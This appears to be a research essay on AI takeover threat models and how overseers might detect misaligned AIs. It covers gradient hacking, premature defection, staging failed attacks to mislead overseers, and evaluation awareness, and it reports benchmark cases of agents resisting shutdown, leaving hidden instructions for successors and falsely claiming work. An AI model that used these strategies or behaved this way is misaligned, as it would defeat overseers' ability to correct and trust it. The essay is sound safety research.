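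*Can the AI afford to wait* also describes how an AI might learn to manipulate its own training so that its goal survives, a technique known as gradient hacking. If it could do this before it was able to take over, training would no longer put it under time pressure. It might also accept a small change in its goal in exchange for becoming more capable. But many small changes can add up to a large one, and the AI might eventually stop wanting what it was waiting to achieve.

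### The most overconfident AI goes first

The blogger titotal (2024) challenges the second condition, good judgement, in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, a post named after a video game player who charges in before his team is ready. When many AIs plan to attack, the first to do so is the one that most underestimates how long it needs to prepare. In titotal's toy model, 1,000 AIs each need ten years to reach an 80 percent chance of victory. Their estimates of that time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years.

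With only ten AIs, the first attack most likely comes at about 7.5 years. Since each AI is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, the chance that none attacks early is one in 1,024 with ten AIs and one in eight with three. In another version, developers release steadily better AIs over five years. Half of the first attacks come within 1.7 years, and the median first attack is 7.6 years premature. The post describes these models as illustrations and doesn't calculate how likely a premature attack is to fail.

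The models also assume that each AI's errors are independent, but AIs trained on similar data may make the same errors. If half the variance came from shared error, the first of 1,000 attacks would still come about 4.6 years early on average, compared with 6.5 years if all errors were independent. If all the error were shared, the 1,000 AIs would behave like one, with an even chance of not attacking early. Differences between AIs therefore matter more than their number, and a thousand copies of one model may be no more likely to give a warning than a single copy.

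One failed attack could also set off others because, as titotal notes, the remaining AIs might expect a crackdown and attack in desperation. An AI at *p* = 0.15 and *s* = 0.95 cooperates, but it defects if news of another AI's failure lowers *s* to 0.90. The first attack would come from misjudgement and the second from a shorter horizon, even though nobody had set a retirement date for the second AI.

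### How well current models know their own chances

Language models tend to overestimate their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks that a model had a 50 percent chance of being able to do. Every model they tested was overconfident, but its choices were roughly rational given its own estimates. An AI that decided rationally but overestimated its chances of success would follow the decision rule and still act too soon.

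Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to turn down more contracts after failures and earned much more as a result, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. All the models remained overconfident. In a separate test on longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Later results are similar. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence (2026)* reports that Gemini, after finishing its tasks, estimated its success rate at 77 percent when the true rate was 22 percent. The size of the error varies widely between models. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots (2026)*, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Titotal's argument requires this variation, because the least accurate AI determines when the first attack comes.

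Strong models can also badly misjudge their chances of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 problems left after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it solved only nine, or 10.3 percent. An AI that overestimated *p* by the same factor of six would act at *s* = 0.95 with a true chance of success just over 0.03.

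Part of the error may come from how the model chose its problems, since picking the ones that look easiest favours those it overrates. An AI that searched through many takeover plans for the most promising one would tend to overrate its choice for the same reason. The model's estimates still had some predictive value. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, compared with five of the other 70. An AI with this kind of judgement could pick a relatively good moment to defect and still be much too early.

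These results count against the idea that AIs gain self-knowledge before dangerous skills, at least in coding and mathematics. It is uncertain whether they carry over to takeover. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expects reckless attempts from weaker systems, but thinks that any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of taking over will behave quite rationally. Another replies that an AI could understand the world well and still reason poorly about its own values and future selves, because training may never have selected for that. An AI can also learn from failed coding contracts, but takeover is hard to practise because a failed rehearsal could expose the AI.

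### Small crimes and small mistakes

Another argument for early warnings is that an AI need not expect punishment for everything short of takeover. People often deceive one another for modest gains, and an AI could likewise embezzle money or hide a mistake because it expects to get away with it. The usual reply is that overseers would undo the gain and shut the AI down once they found out. That reply is strongest for an AI with much to lose, like the one that held back from theft in the earlier example, and weaker for an AI with poor prospects, which has less reason to hold back.

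A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* thinks an AI of roughly human ability would more often pursue its aims in ways that involve admitting its values differ from other people's. It would admit this only if it thought honesty was safe. Overseers who punish every such admission would therefore teach AIs to stay silent.

Uneven skill makes the fourth condition, no slips, hard to meet, because a hidden plan requires many skills and weakness in just one can expose it. An AI may be excellent at finding security flaws but poor at explaining a missing payment. titotal imagines an AI assigned to build a car factory that gives itself away by building a secret biological laboratory in the basement.

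### Staged and misread attempts

An AI could stage a failed defection by letting a weak safeguard stop it, so that overseers would rely on the same safeguard with stronger models. Or it might stage one to frighten them into halting a rival project that threatened its plans. Overseers will probably retrain or shut down an AI they catch, so staging makes sense only if a hidden copy or a successor would benefit. Suppose an AI about to be retired has a 0.10 chance of success if it defects, and a staged failure would give its successor a 0.30 chance. If success is worth 100, defecting is worth 10 and staging is worth 30*q*, where *q* is again the chance that the successor shares its goal and can act on it. The AI therefore stages a failure if *q* is above one third. Overseers shouldn't credit a safeguard with stopping an attempt until they have tested it independently.

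Honest mistakes by overseers are probably more common. *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* argues that many of the methods used to study AI scheming are not rigorous enough, even though the results could influence policy. Suppose overseers would see an apparent takeover attempt from 10 percent of misaligned AIs and would mistakenly see one from 1 percent of aligned AIs. If they initially think an AI has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, seeing an apparent attempt should raise their estimate to about 53 percent. That is a good reason to restrict the AI, but there is still about a 47 percent chance that it is aligned and they have misread it.

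The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real attempt because it was clumsy. The first AI to attack is likely to misjudge its chances and may also be bad at attacking, and titotal worries that a laughable failure could reassure people. Its incompetence would be weak evidence about more patient AIs. If those AIs came from similar training, the failure should make overseers more suspicious of them, even if they had behaved well.

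Overseers might not be able to tell what caused a real failed attempt, especially if the AI misjudged its chances. In that case *p* and *s* may not have changed, so a search of access logs and retirement notices would find nothing. Overseers could put the same model back in the same situation without its new access, or without the news that it was about to retire, and see whether it tried again. This works only if the model does not recognise the repeat as a test.

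### What would restore silence

Developers now replace models often and run many different ones, which have uneven skills and judge their own chances poorly. If misaligned AIs were common under these conditions, at least one would probably reveal itself. Suppose 20 different models were misaligned and each had a 10 percent chance of revealing itself within a year. The chance that none did would be about 12 percent. If only one model were misaligned, that chance would be 90 percent. A lack of failed attempts is therefore better evidence that misalignment is not widespread than that any particular AI is safe.

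Several changes would make defection without warning more likely again. Longer model lifetimes would give an AI more time to wait, as would goals that carried over from one model to the next. If most of the world relied on copies of one model, overseers would lose the benefit of differences between AIs. Better self-assessment would also help an AI wait, and developers have good commercial reasons to train for it, because an agent that can judge its own abilities wastes less time and money. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude models' overconfidence on short coding tasks fell as their general ability rose, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

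Overseers could also eliminate warning signs by correcting only the failures they see. If they retrain every AI that slips and keep the rest, a growing share of the remaining misaligned AIs will be patient ones that never slip. In the earlier example, these make up half of all misaligned AIs at the start, but about 73 percent of those that pass 1,000 observations. Overseers would see fewer incidents each year and might take this as proof that their training was working.

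## Evaluations that vary the end date and the AI's power separately

An experiment can vary an AI's expected end date while holding its leverage fixed, or vary its leverage while holding the end date fixed. This is rarely possible in ordinary use. The decision rule suggests a design with four conditions, which published evaluations only partly match.

### Four conditions

A tester would give many copies of one model the same task and the same chance to misbehave, such as altering a log that overseers rely on. The tester would tell some copies that the developer will retire the model within days, and others that it will keep the model for years. In each group, half the copies would have enough access to make success likely, and half would face a safeguard that would probably stop them. Every copy would receive information about both retirement and its access, so that only the details differed.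 The tester would also need to tell every copy that its permissions will not grow, so that none waits for more power.

With *W* at 100, the AI's required pay in each condition is *pW*(1 − *s*):

| | Low leverage (*p* = 0.10) | High leverage (*p* = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Distant end (*s* = 0.95) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Near end (*s* = 0.80) | 2 | 8 |

The AI defects when its required pay exceeds *c*. If *c* is always 1, the AI cooperates only when the end is distant and its leverage is low. Real runs would be less uniform. If *c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 in each run, the AI defects in 5 percent of runs with a distant end and low leverage, 20 percent when only the end is near or only its leverage is high, and 80 percent when the end is near and its leverage is high.

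The horizon explanation predicts more defection when the end is near, with leverage held fixed, and the power explanation predicts more when leverage is high, with the end date held fixed. Both predictions can be correct, as they are here. If the model did not defect in any condition, it might be aligned, waiting for a better chance, or aware that it was being tested.

### When the two effects combine

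If the two effects in this example added up, each would contribute 15 percentage points and the AI would defect in 35 percent of runs with a near end and high leverage. It actually defects in 80 percent of them. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of leverage depends on the end date. An interaction this large would be a reason for overseers to take the most care when they retire an AI that still has broad access.

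The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Each change multiplies the defection rate by four, and the two together multiply it by sixteen, so the results show an interaction when measured as differences but none when measured as ratios. A tester who chose the scale after seeing the results could report either finding. If the effects only added, that would be evidence against the rule, which multiplies *p* by (1 − *s*). It might mean that the end date affects the model in some runs and leverage affects it in others.

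The strength of each change matters too. If *c* varied only from 0 to 2, the AI would defect in 25 percent of runs in the mildest condition and in every run in the other three. High leverage would then seem to have no added effect when the end is near, because the AI would already be defecting in every run.

### Graded doses

Testing only two levels of each factor can show that the factor matters but not where defection begins. Under the rule, the AI defects once its expected remaining time falls below *pW*/*c* periods. With *W* at 100 and *c* at 1, that threshold is 10 periods at *p* = 0.10, 20 at *p* = 0.20 and 40 at *p* = 0.40. A tester who combined several end dates with several levels of leverage could check whether doubling *p* doubles the remaining time at which defection starts. A model that only reacted to the word "retirement" would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

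These figures assume a constant risk of retirement. If the retirement date is known, a model could behave equally well until the last moment whether it has one, four or twelve weeks' notice. Testers should therefore also vary the chance of retirement, for example by describing a weekly review with a stated probability of retiring the model.

Models may respond more to how a game's length is described than to the length itself. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play the prisoner's dilemma for a known one, two or four rounds, or with a 0, 50 or 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, which gives the same expected lengths. Average cooperation was 16, 21 and 24 percent with a known length, and 33, 38 and 38 percent with a stated chance of continuing.

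The models cooperated twice as often when the instructions described a single round as having a zero chance of continuing, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 to 100 percent. People in the original experiment cooperated about 10 percent of the time under either description. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may interpret such instructions better. Even so, a tester should describe each end date in at least two ways and check that the results agree.

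Testers can also vary how difficult misconduct is. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies how the environment responds when an agent tries to misuse a tool, from blocking the attempt outright to creating obstacles the agent can overcome. Some agents are also told that they are liable for violations, with penalties as severe as termination. An agent can avoid these penalties by behaving well, so the threat should deter misconduct, whereas a retirement that comes regardless leaves the agent with less to lose.

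### AM-Bench

In AM-Bench, Zhang and colleagues removed the threat and the opportunity in turn, a design close to the four-condition layout. They borrowed the structure from the fraud triangle, a criminological theory that explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. The benchmark has 35 scenarios, which combine five kinds of threat with seven industries. With both threat and opportunity present, the researchers collected 25 responses per scenario from each of ten models, or 875 per model.

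In one scenario, an administrative agent called ARIA learns from company email that its trial will end on May 8. It also learns that a technician can extend it. After ARIA finishes its routine tasks, a message tells it that the queue is closed and gives it one more chance to act. Another AI model judges whether ARIA tried to influence the technician to keep itself running. On 105 responses, this judge agreed well with a human expert about misconduct (a score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

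The next table shows how often five of the models took a misaligned action. The "if additive" column is the threat-only rate plus the opportunity-only rate, minus the rate with neither. The margins assume 875 independent runs per condition, which fits the published percentages for the reduced conditions.

| Model | Both | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither | If additive | Gap in points, with 95% margin |
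|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% | 69.1% | −7.0 ± 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 14.1% | 35.1% | 0.7% | 48.5% | +6.1 ± 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 6.7% | 18.4% | 1.1% | 24.0% | +9.1 ± 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 0.5% | 19.9% | −5.6 ± 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | −0.6 ± 0.7 |

The effects combine differently in different models. Of the ten models, four misbehaved more than the sum of the separate effects would predict, and six misbehaved less. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four, a result that would be expected if a threat gave them a stronger reason to use an opportunity. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were among the six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved so rarely that its results provide almost no evidence about how the effects combine.

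For both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, the apparent interaction between threat and opportunity reverses when misconduct is measured in odds. If each factor had multiplied Gemini 3 Flash's odds of misconduct by as much in combination as it did alone, the model would have misbehaved in about 93 percent of runs, but it did so in 54.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 also falls well short of the rate predicted this way. The calculation depends heavily on the rate with neither factor present, which rests on only a handful of cases, but it shows why a claim that threat and opportunity "reinforce each other" needs a stated scale.

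GPT-5.4 mini misbehaved more when given the opportunity alone than when given both the opportunity and a threat, by 3.8 points, give or take about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues hesitate to dismiss this as noise because GPT-5.4 nano showed the same pattern. The threat may have made these models more cautious or led them to suspect a test. Neither the horizon-driven nor the power-driven explanation of defection predicts that adding a threat would reduce misconduct.

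### What AM-Bench leaves untested

Only seven of the 35 scenarios threaten the agent with shutdown or suspension. The other 28 involve a change of objectives, a weaker model, worse tools or fewer resources, and the published comparison pools all five kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 62.1 to 34.5 percent without the threat, but most of the runs came from scenarios that did not threaten to shorten the agent's operating time.

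Some of those other threats resemble a loss of future power. A healthcare agent called HELIX learns that it will lose its diagnostic tools, and a sales agent called ORION has its running time cut in half. Under the growth rule, an AI that expects *p* to fall has a reason to defect sooner, even if it expects to run for years. Results that pool these threats with shutdown therefore can't separate the horizon explanation from the power explanation. The shutdown and goal-change scenarios tended to produce more misconduct than the rest, but the researchers caution that there are too few scenarios to rank the threats.

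AM-Bench also compares a threat with no threat, while the four-condition design compares a near end date with a distant one. An agent that reads about its shutdown learns that it is in conflict with the company as well as when it will be shut down. It may react to the conflict rather than the date, and a version with the shutdown two years away would help distinguish the two.

The opportunities are also a poor substitute for leverage. An insurance agent called ARGUS can delay the expense claims of a colleague who wants it shut down, and HELIX can delete a shutdown review from a manager's calendar. Each opportunity makes one piece of misconduct possible, but neither gives the agent a lasting ability to resist its overseers. Removing the opportunity makes the misconduct impossible, whereas a low-leverage condition would leave the same act available but likely to fail.

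### Does it matter whether misconduct would work?

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested something closer to *p*. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, independently varying 12 features, including whether the AI faced replacement and whether its misconduct would achieve anything. In one setting, an assistant could withhold an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. In the version where this would achieve nothing, the user was due to meet the recipient later that day, so withholding the email would not keep the information from them.

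Whether the act would work had only a small effect on the models' misconduct. The researchers take this as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the misconduct, which counts against both explanations, since the rule depends on *p*. But they note that the models may not have noticed whether the act would work, because the clues were often subtle, while threats and conflicts took up several paragraphs. They also note that much of the misconduct was mild, and that a model might weigh its chances more carefully before a serious act.

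Threats had less consistent effects than conflicts between the AI's goals and those of the people around it. Where a stated goal or a goal conflict had a large effect, it increased misconduct in 92 percent of cases. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ordering. It tested five models on 400 tasks, with and without a long-term goal such as securing their own continued deployment. Pressure alone, usually a warning that the agent would lose its role if it failed, raised the rate of scheming by 2 to 8.5 percentage points. An explicit goal raised the rate to between 74 and 81 percent in the four models with published figures, and adding pressure to the goal had little further effect.

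The absolute rates of scheming in *SchemeArena* are doubtful. Ruan and colleagues checked their AI judge against human labels and report 83 percent accuracy and 83 percent precision, with every case of scheming found. Those figures are possible only if the judge also flagged every innocent record in the check. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy, although a judge that flags records this readily may do so merely because they mention a goal.

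Both results suggest that a test of end dates or leverage should also control the agent's goal. An agent told to stay deployed is following an instruction when it resists retirement, so its resistance is weak evidence of what it would do without that instruction. An agent with no lasting goal has little reason to care about its end date.

*Propensity Inference* did not test for an interaction, because its statistical model adds the effects of the 12 features on a log-odds scale. The data might allow such a test. Seven of the 11 workplaces vary both the threat and whether misconduct would work, and under the sampling plan, even the smallest of the four combinations should have more than 15,000 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues have released the transcripts, so other researchers could run the analysis. However, many models never misbehaved in many of the workplaces, and those samples would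 contribute little.

### How tuning a scenario can create an effect

Models usually behave well in the first version of a test, so researchers revise it until something goes wrong. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a shutdown scenario and runs each ten times. If the true rate of misconduct is 10 percent in every version, the worst version will most likely show three cases by chance. The tester keeps that version, removes the shutdown threat and runs it ten more times. These runs will produce about one case, so the threat will seem to have tripled the rate although it had no effect.

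Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They reduced the problem by trying each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. *SchemeArena* is more prone to it because Ruan and colleagues built their scenarios with a long-term goal and a hint, then kept only those in which at least one model schemed. A tester using the four-condition design should use all four conditions equally when revising scenarios, then collect new data for the comparison.

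### How many runs a test needs

Detecting small differences requires many runs. A tester needs about 430 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Pooling all of AM-Bench's scenarios gives twice as many, but its seven shutdown scenarios provide only 175. With that many per condition, a tester could reliably detect a rise from 5 percent only if the new rate was about 14 percent or higher.

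An interaction is harder to detect because its estimate combines the random error of four rates. Suppose the true rates are 5 percent in the mildest condition, 10 percent in each of the two middle conditions, and 20 percent with a near end and high leverage. If the two effects simply added together, the last rate would be 15 percent. Detecting that five-point gap takes about 1,220 runs per condition, or nearly 4,900 in all.

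If a model never misbehaves in 875 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 0.34 percent, or about 3,400 times in a million sessions. That is the upper limit at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without misbehavior to lower it to 0.01 percent.

These calculations treat every run as independent, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to produce similar results. In AM-Bench, the Gemini models' rates ranged from near zero in some scenarios to 100 percent in others. If half of the variation came from differences between scenarios, 875 runs would be about as informative about new scenarios as 67 independent runs. It is therefore better to spend extra money on more scenarios than on repeats.

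### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change what it does. AM-Bench tries to prevent it by telling agents that they are in live production and letting them discover the threat in their ordinary work. This does not always work, but a model that suspects a test may still misbehave. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned that another system would replace it and considered that the replacement might be a test of its main instruction, yet it still wrote directions for its successor into a shared file that nobody would review.

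Researchers now study evaluation awareness in its own right. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring it in frontier models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how a model internally represents a test from what it says about the test. The distinction matters because most evaluations can count only the suspicions a model writes down. Ruan and colleagues saw none in their models' reasoning but could not rule out unspoken ones.

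In a test with several conditions, an AI's awareness that it is being tested distorts the results most when that awareness differs between conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how suspicion varied between conditions in three Claude 4.5 models, which voiced it more often than the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Goal conflicts and threats changed the odds of suspicion by a factor of two at most. The researchers were surprised that the odds changed by about as much depending on whether anyone would review the AI's actions and whether misconduct would work.

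Even changes of that size can produce a false result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of runs when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. Neither the end date nor leverage directly affects its conduct, but a near end and high leverage each double the odds that it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a third of runs when the end is distant and leverage is low, it will misbehave in 13 percent of runs under those conditions, 10 percent with one change and 7 percent with both. The tester would wrongly conclude that a near end and high leverage each make the model safer.

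Discarding the suspicious runs would not work in general, though it would fix this example. A model may not voice its suspicions, and the runs in which it does may be the ones in which it thinks hardest about what it could gain. Testers can instead publish the rates of suspicion and misconduct in each condition. If suspicion differs sharply between conditions, they should not draw strong conclusions from the comparison.

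### End dates can be real, but great power cannot

Developers decide when to retire a model, so they can vary its end date truthfully. Suppose a developer has already decided to retire a model in March. The developer could mention the date in half of the model's sessions from January and in the rest from February, then compare the two groups during January. The notice would be true, so the model could not catch the developer in a lie. The developer could also give individual copies different end dates, although an AI that cared more about its goal than about any one copy might ignore those dates.

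Giving a possibly misaligned AI the means to defeat its overseers is unsafe, so testers have to stage high leverage with invented passwords, simulated networks or safeguards that only seem to be broken. A capable model may recognize the staging, as GPT-6 Astra often claimed to in the supply-chain tests. Suppose the staged access would give the AI a 0.40 chance of success if it were real, but the AI assigns only a 0.20 probability to its being real. Its own estimate of *p* is then 0.08. With *c* at 1 and *s* at 0.95, it cooperates, although it would defect if it believed the access was real.

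A developer can therefore run the two low-leverage conditions honestly but has to stage the two high-leverage ones, which biases the comparison toward the end date. Suppose a near end and high leverage would each raise misconduct from 5 to 20 percent if the model believed in them. If the model recognizes half the time that the access is staged, and then behaves as it does with low leverage, high leverage will appear to raise misconduct to only 12.5 percent. The end date will seem to have twice the effect of power, even though their effects are equal. Good evidence for the horizon explanation will also be easier to collect, whichever explanation is correct.

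Honest tests of end dates show only what a model does near retirement while its leverage is low. An AI at *p* = 0.04 cooperates even when *s* falls to 0.80, but at *p* = 0.40 it would defect at the same end date. A model with far more access might therefore still defect near retirement, even if its developer had retired several earlier models without incident. The chance to misbehave may also be staged when the end date is real, and a model could recognise the staging.

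Evaluations can give an AI real power if the amount is small. Companies often extend an agent's permissions one team at a time. If they chose the order at random, they could compare agents that already had the new access with those still waiting for it. No agent would receive more power than the company had already decided to grant. Developers can also remove access from some copies and see whether minor misconduct falls. These tests could reveal an AI that takes small opportunities to defect, but an AI waiting for a large one has reason to ignore them.

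### Training that brings out hidden tendencies

Another approach avoids staging the dangerous situation. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, give a model a little extra training on examples of the behaviour they are looking for, changing only a small share of its parameters. They expect a model that already has the behaviour to show it widely after less training than one that doesn't.

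The researchers first tested this on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair had a planted flaw that appeared only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. In one case, the flaw was that the model argued against its own shutdown. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing out the flaws without mentioning the lack of review, and the flawed models showed them no more often than their partners did. They then trained both models in each pair on 450 examples, letting only 5 percent of the parameters change. After this training, every flawed model showed its flaw more strongly than its partner did. When the researchers let too many parameters change, the difference disappeared because both models learned the behaviour.

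The method also found flaws nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but ordinary test questions did not reveal this. When training could change only 5 percent of the trainable values, the model reached 64 percent of the level of false claims produced by unrestricted training. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive earlier search had never drawn out of the model.

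With this method, overseers don't have to reproduce the exact conditions under which an AI would defect. The method doesn't rely on fake access, so a model can't defeat it just by recognising that its access is fake. But the evidence comes from models with at most 35 billion parameters, and the researchers have not compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, which are easy to write for a plea against shutdown but much harder for a takeover plan that nobody has thought of.

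If the training shows that a model tends to avoid shutdown, overseers would still not know whether it would act as retirement approached or once it had enough access to resist. Researchers could extend the method by using two sets of examples of the same misconduct, one in which it occurs just before a retirement and one in which it occurs just after a gain in access. If a model learned one set much faster than comparable models did, that might indicate which situation it was already disposed to exploit. However, the differences could be too small to measure, because training on either set might bring out misconduct in general.

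The planted flaws were also habits from earlier training. A strategic AI might have no habit of defecting and defect only when it works out that it would gain. Extra training might then have no habit to strengthen, and the model would learn the examples no faster than an aligned one.

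## What monitoring of deployed systems can show

Monitoring provides evidence from real work, where a model has real access and less reason to suspect a test, so evaluation awareness should distort the results less. But developers rarely choose retirement dates or permissions at random, and when an incident follows several changes at once, overseers have to work out which of them mattered.

### Which records overseers need

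A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed between updates, so it retains no new information between sessions unless it keeps notes. Information about its retirement date can come only from its training data or from text it reads in a session, such as its instructions, an email or a web page. The date of a public announcement is therefore a poor guide to when the model could have had this information. Overseers should record whether the model received any text about retirement or retraining in each session.

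Overseers also need the dates of every change in access, tools, computing budget and number of copies, and of every update that could have changed the model's skill. Under the growth rule, a power-driven AI may act when its power stops growing, so the log should include decisions to stop widening access as well as decisions to widen it. A record of the agent's requests would let overseers look for a gradual or sudden rise in what it asks for.

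Serious incidents are rare, so the log should also include near misses, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked. Reviewers should decide what counts as a near miss before they see the dates, because someone who knows that a model was due to retire on Friday may read too much into an odd action on Thursday.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks an investigation should establish. This includes which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. It also includes whether copies of a model worked together and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. These findings would help explain a single incident. To compare explanations across many incidents, overseers also need the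 same records from days without incidents, because they can't calculate a rate from the incidents alone.

### Comparing incident rates around dates

Suppose a developer has logged six incidents, and four of them fall in the 10 percent of days nearest a retirement. If retirement had no effect and incidents were equally likely on any day, each would have a 10 percent chance of falling in that window. The chance of at least four doing so is

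15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. This is the chance of seeing such a cluster if retirement is irrelevant, which is different from the chance that retirement is irrelevant.

The calculation assumes that overseers chose the window in advance. If they tried five kinds of date and four window lengths, they made 20 comparisons. If those comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one would produce a result this striking by luck is about 2.5 percent. A cluster found by searching is therefore much weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

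It also assumes that the model was equally busy every day. If the 10 percent of days nearest retirement contained 25 percent of its sessions, perhaps because users were rushing to finish projects, the chance of at least four incidents in the window would rise to 3.8 percent. Overseers should therefore count incidents per session or per hour of work where they can.

Incidents may also share a cause. If one faulty tool produced three of the four incidents near retirement, overseers have only two independent events inside the window and two outside it. At least two of four events would fall in the window by chance about 5 percent of the time.

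Overseers can use the same method for gains in access, but the window should depend on which explanation they are testing. To test the power explanation, they should start the window when the AI gains access or when its access stops growing. To test the horizon explanation, they should use two windows, one covering the days before the expected end and one covering the days after the AI could have learned of it.

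### Why a cluster near retirement may have another cause

Developers often retire a model because they have a stronger one ready. Around the same time, they may give the old model access to new systems so that it can hand over its work, and the engineers who usually monitor it may shift their attention to the new model. Either change could produce a cluster of incidents around the retirement. So could the new model's greater skill, if the incident log pools the two models.

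The invented figures below come from 2,000 days of operation, added up across several models.

| | Access widened in the past two weeks | No recent change in access |
|---|---|---|
| Near retirement | 12 incidents in 150 days (8 per 100) | 1 incident in 50 days (2 per 100) |
| Other days | 8 incidents in 100 days (8 per 100) | 34 incidents in 1,700 days (2 per 100) |

Within each column, the incident rate is the same whether or not retirement is near. Overseers who ignored changes in access would find 6.5 incidents per 100 days near retirement and 2.3 on other days, and might wrongly conclude that retirement nearly triples the risk. The rates differ because three quarters of the days near retirement also followed a change in access, compared with about one in 18 of the other days.

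To separate the two causes, overseers need days when only one was present, and there are few of them. If retirement doubled the incident rate when access had not changed, the 50 days in the top right cell would produce two incidents on average instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Overseers would need about 450 such days to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling.

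Overseers can avoid part of this problem by comparing sessions from the same day that mention the retirement with sessions that don't, because the model and the date are then the same. They would still have to compare similar tasks with similar permissions, since a session that mentions the retirement is more likely to involve handing over work.

Launch delays can also help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a successor arrives two months late but the old model's instructions still contain the original retirement date. A cluster of incidents before that date would support the horizon explanation, because the model expected to be retired then. If the incidents cluster around the actual launch instead, that would point to the successor or to changes in access.

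### A year of vending machine emails

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation with a complete log. AI agents, usually four per run, each run a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and drops out after failing to pay it for ten days in a row. The study covered 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs with 13 models. The agents had instructions to run their businesses profitably but no guidance about honesty.

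The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a proposal to coordinate prices or divide the market, or a false factual claim. An AI judge classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. By this measure, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned, and every run had some. False claims made up about 65 percent of the misaligned emails.

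Li and colleagues then examined what had happened before each email. They allowed for different baseline rates among models and runs, and corrected for testing five conditions at once. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means misaligned emails were more likely under that condition.

| Condition before the email | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent had recently sent a misaligned email | 1.65 | 1.25 to 2.18 |
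| The sender was low on stock | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Another 30 days of the year had passed | 0.895 | 0.836 to 0.959 |
| The sender's revenue was falling | 0.85 | 0.28 to 2.45 |
| Both agents ran on models from the same developer | 1.12 | 0.74 to 1.68 |

Misconduct fell over the year, although the researchers had expected it to rise, partly because defection tends to concentrate near a known end. If the decline was steady, the odds of a misaligned email at the end of the year were about a quarter of those at the start, enough to lower a rate of 20 percent to about 6 percent.

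This is evidence against a gradual build-up, but it doesn't rule out an endgame effect. The regression fits a single trend to the whole year, so it could miss a burst of misconduct in the final week, when the reputation model would predict one. Li and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the decline. Agents may have tested their rivals early and then settled into a routine, they may have stopped bothering to influence rivals as the year ran out, or the worst-behaved agents may have gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy can't be the whole explanation, because individual agents also behaved better as the year went on. The researchers say that distinguishing among these reasons would require simulations of different lengths or with different rules for dropping out.

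Of the five conditions, falling revenue is the most like an approaching shutdown, since an agent that can't pay its fees drops out. The study provides little evidence about its effect. Only 196 emails came from agents with enough history to measure a trend, and the interval ranges from a large fall in misconduct to more than a doubling.

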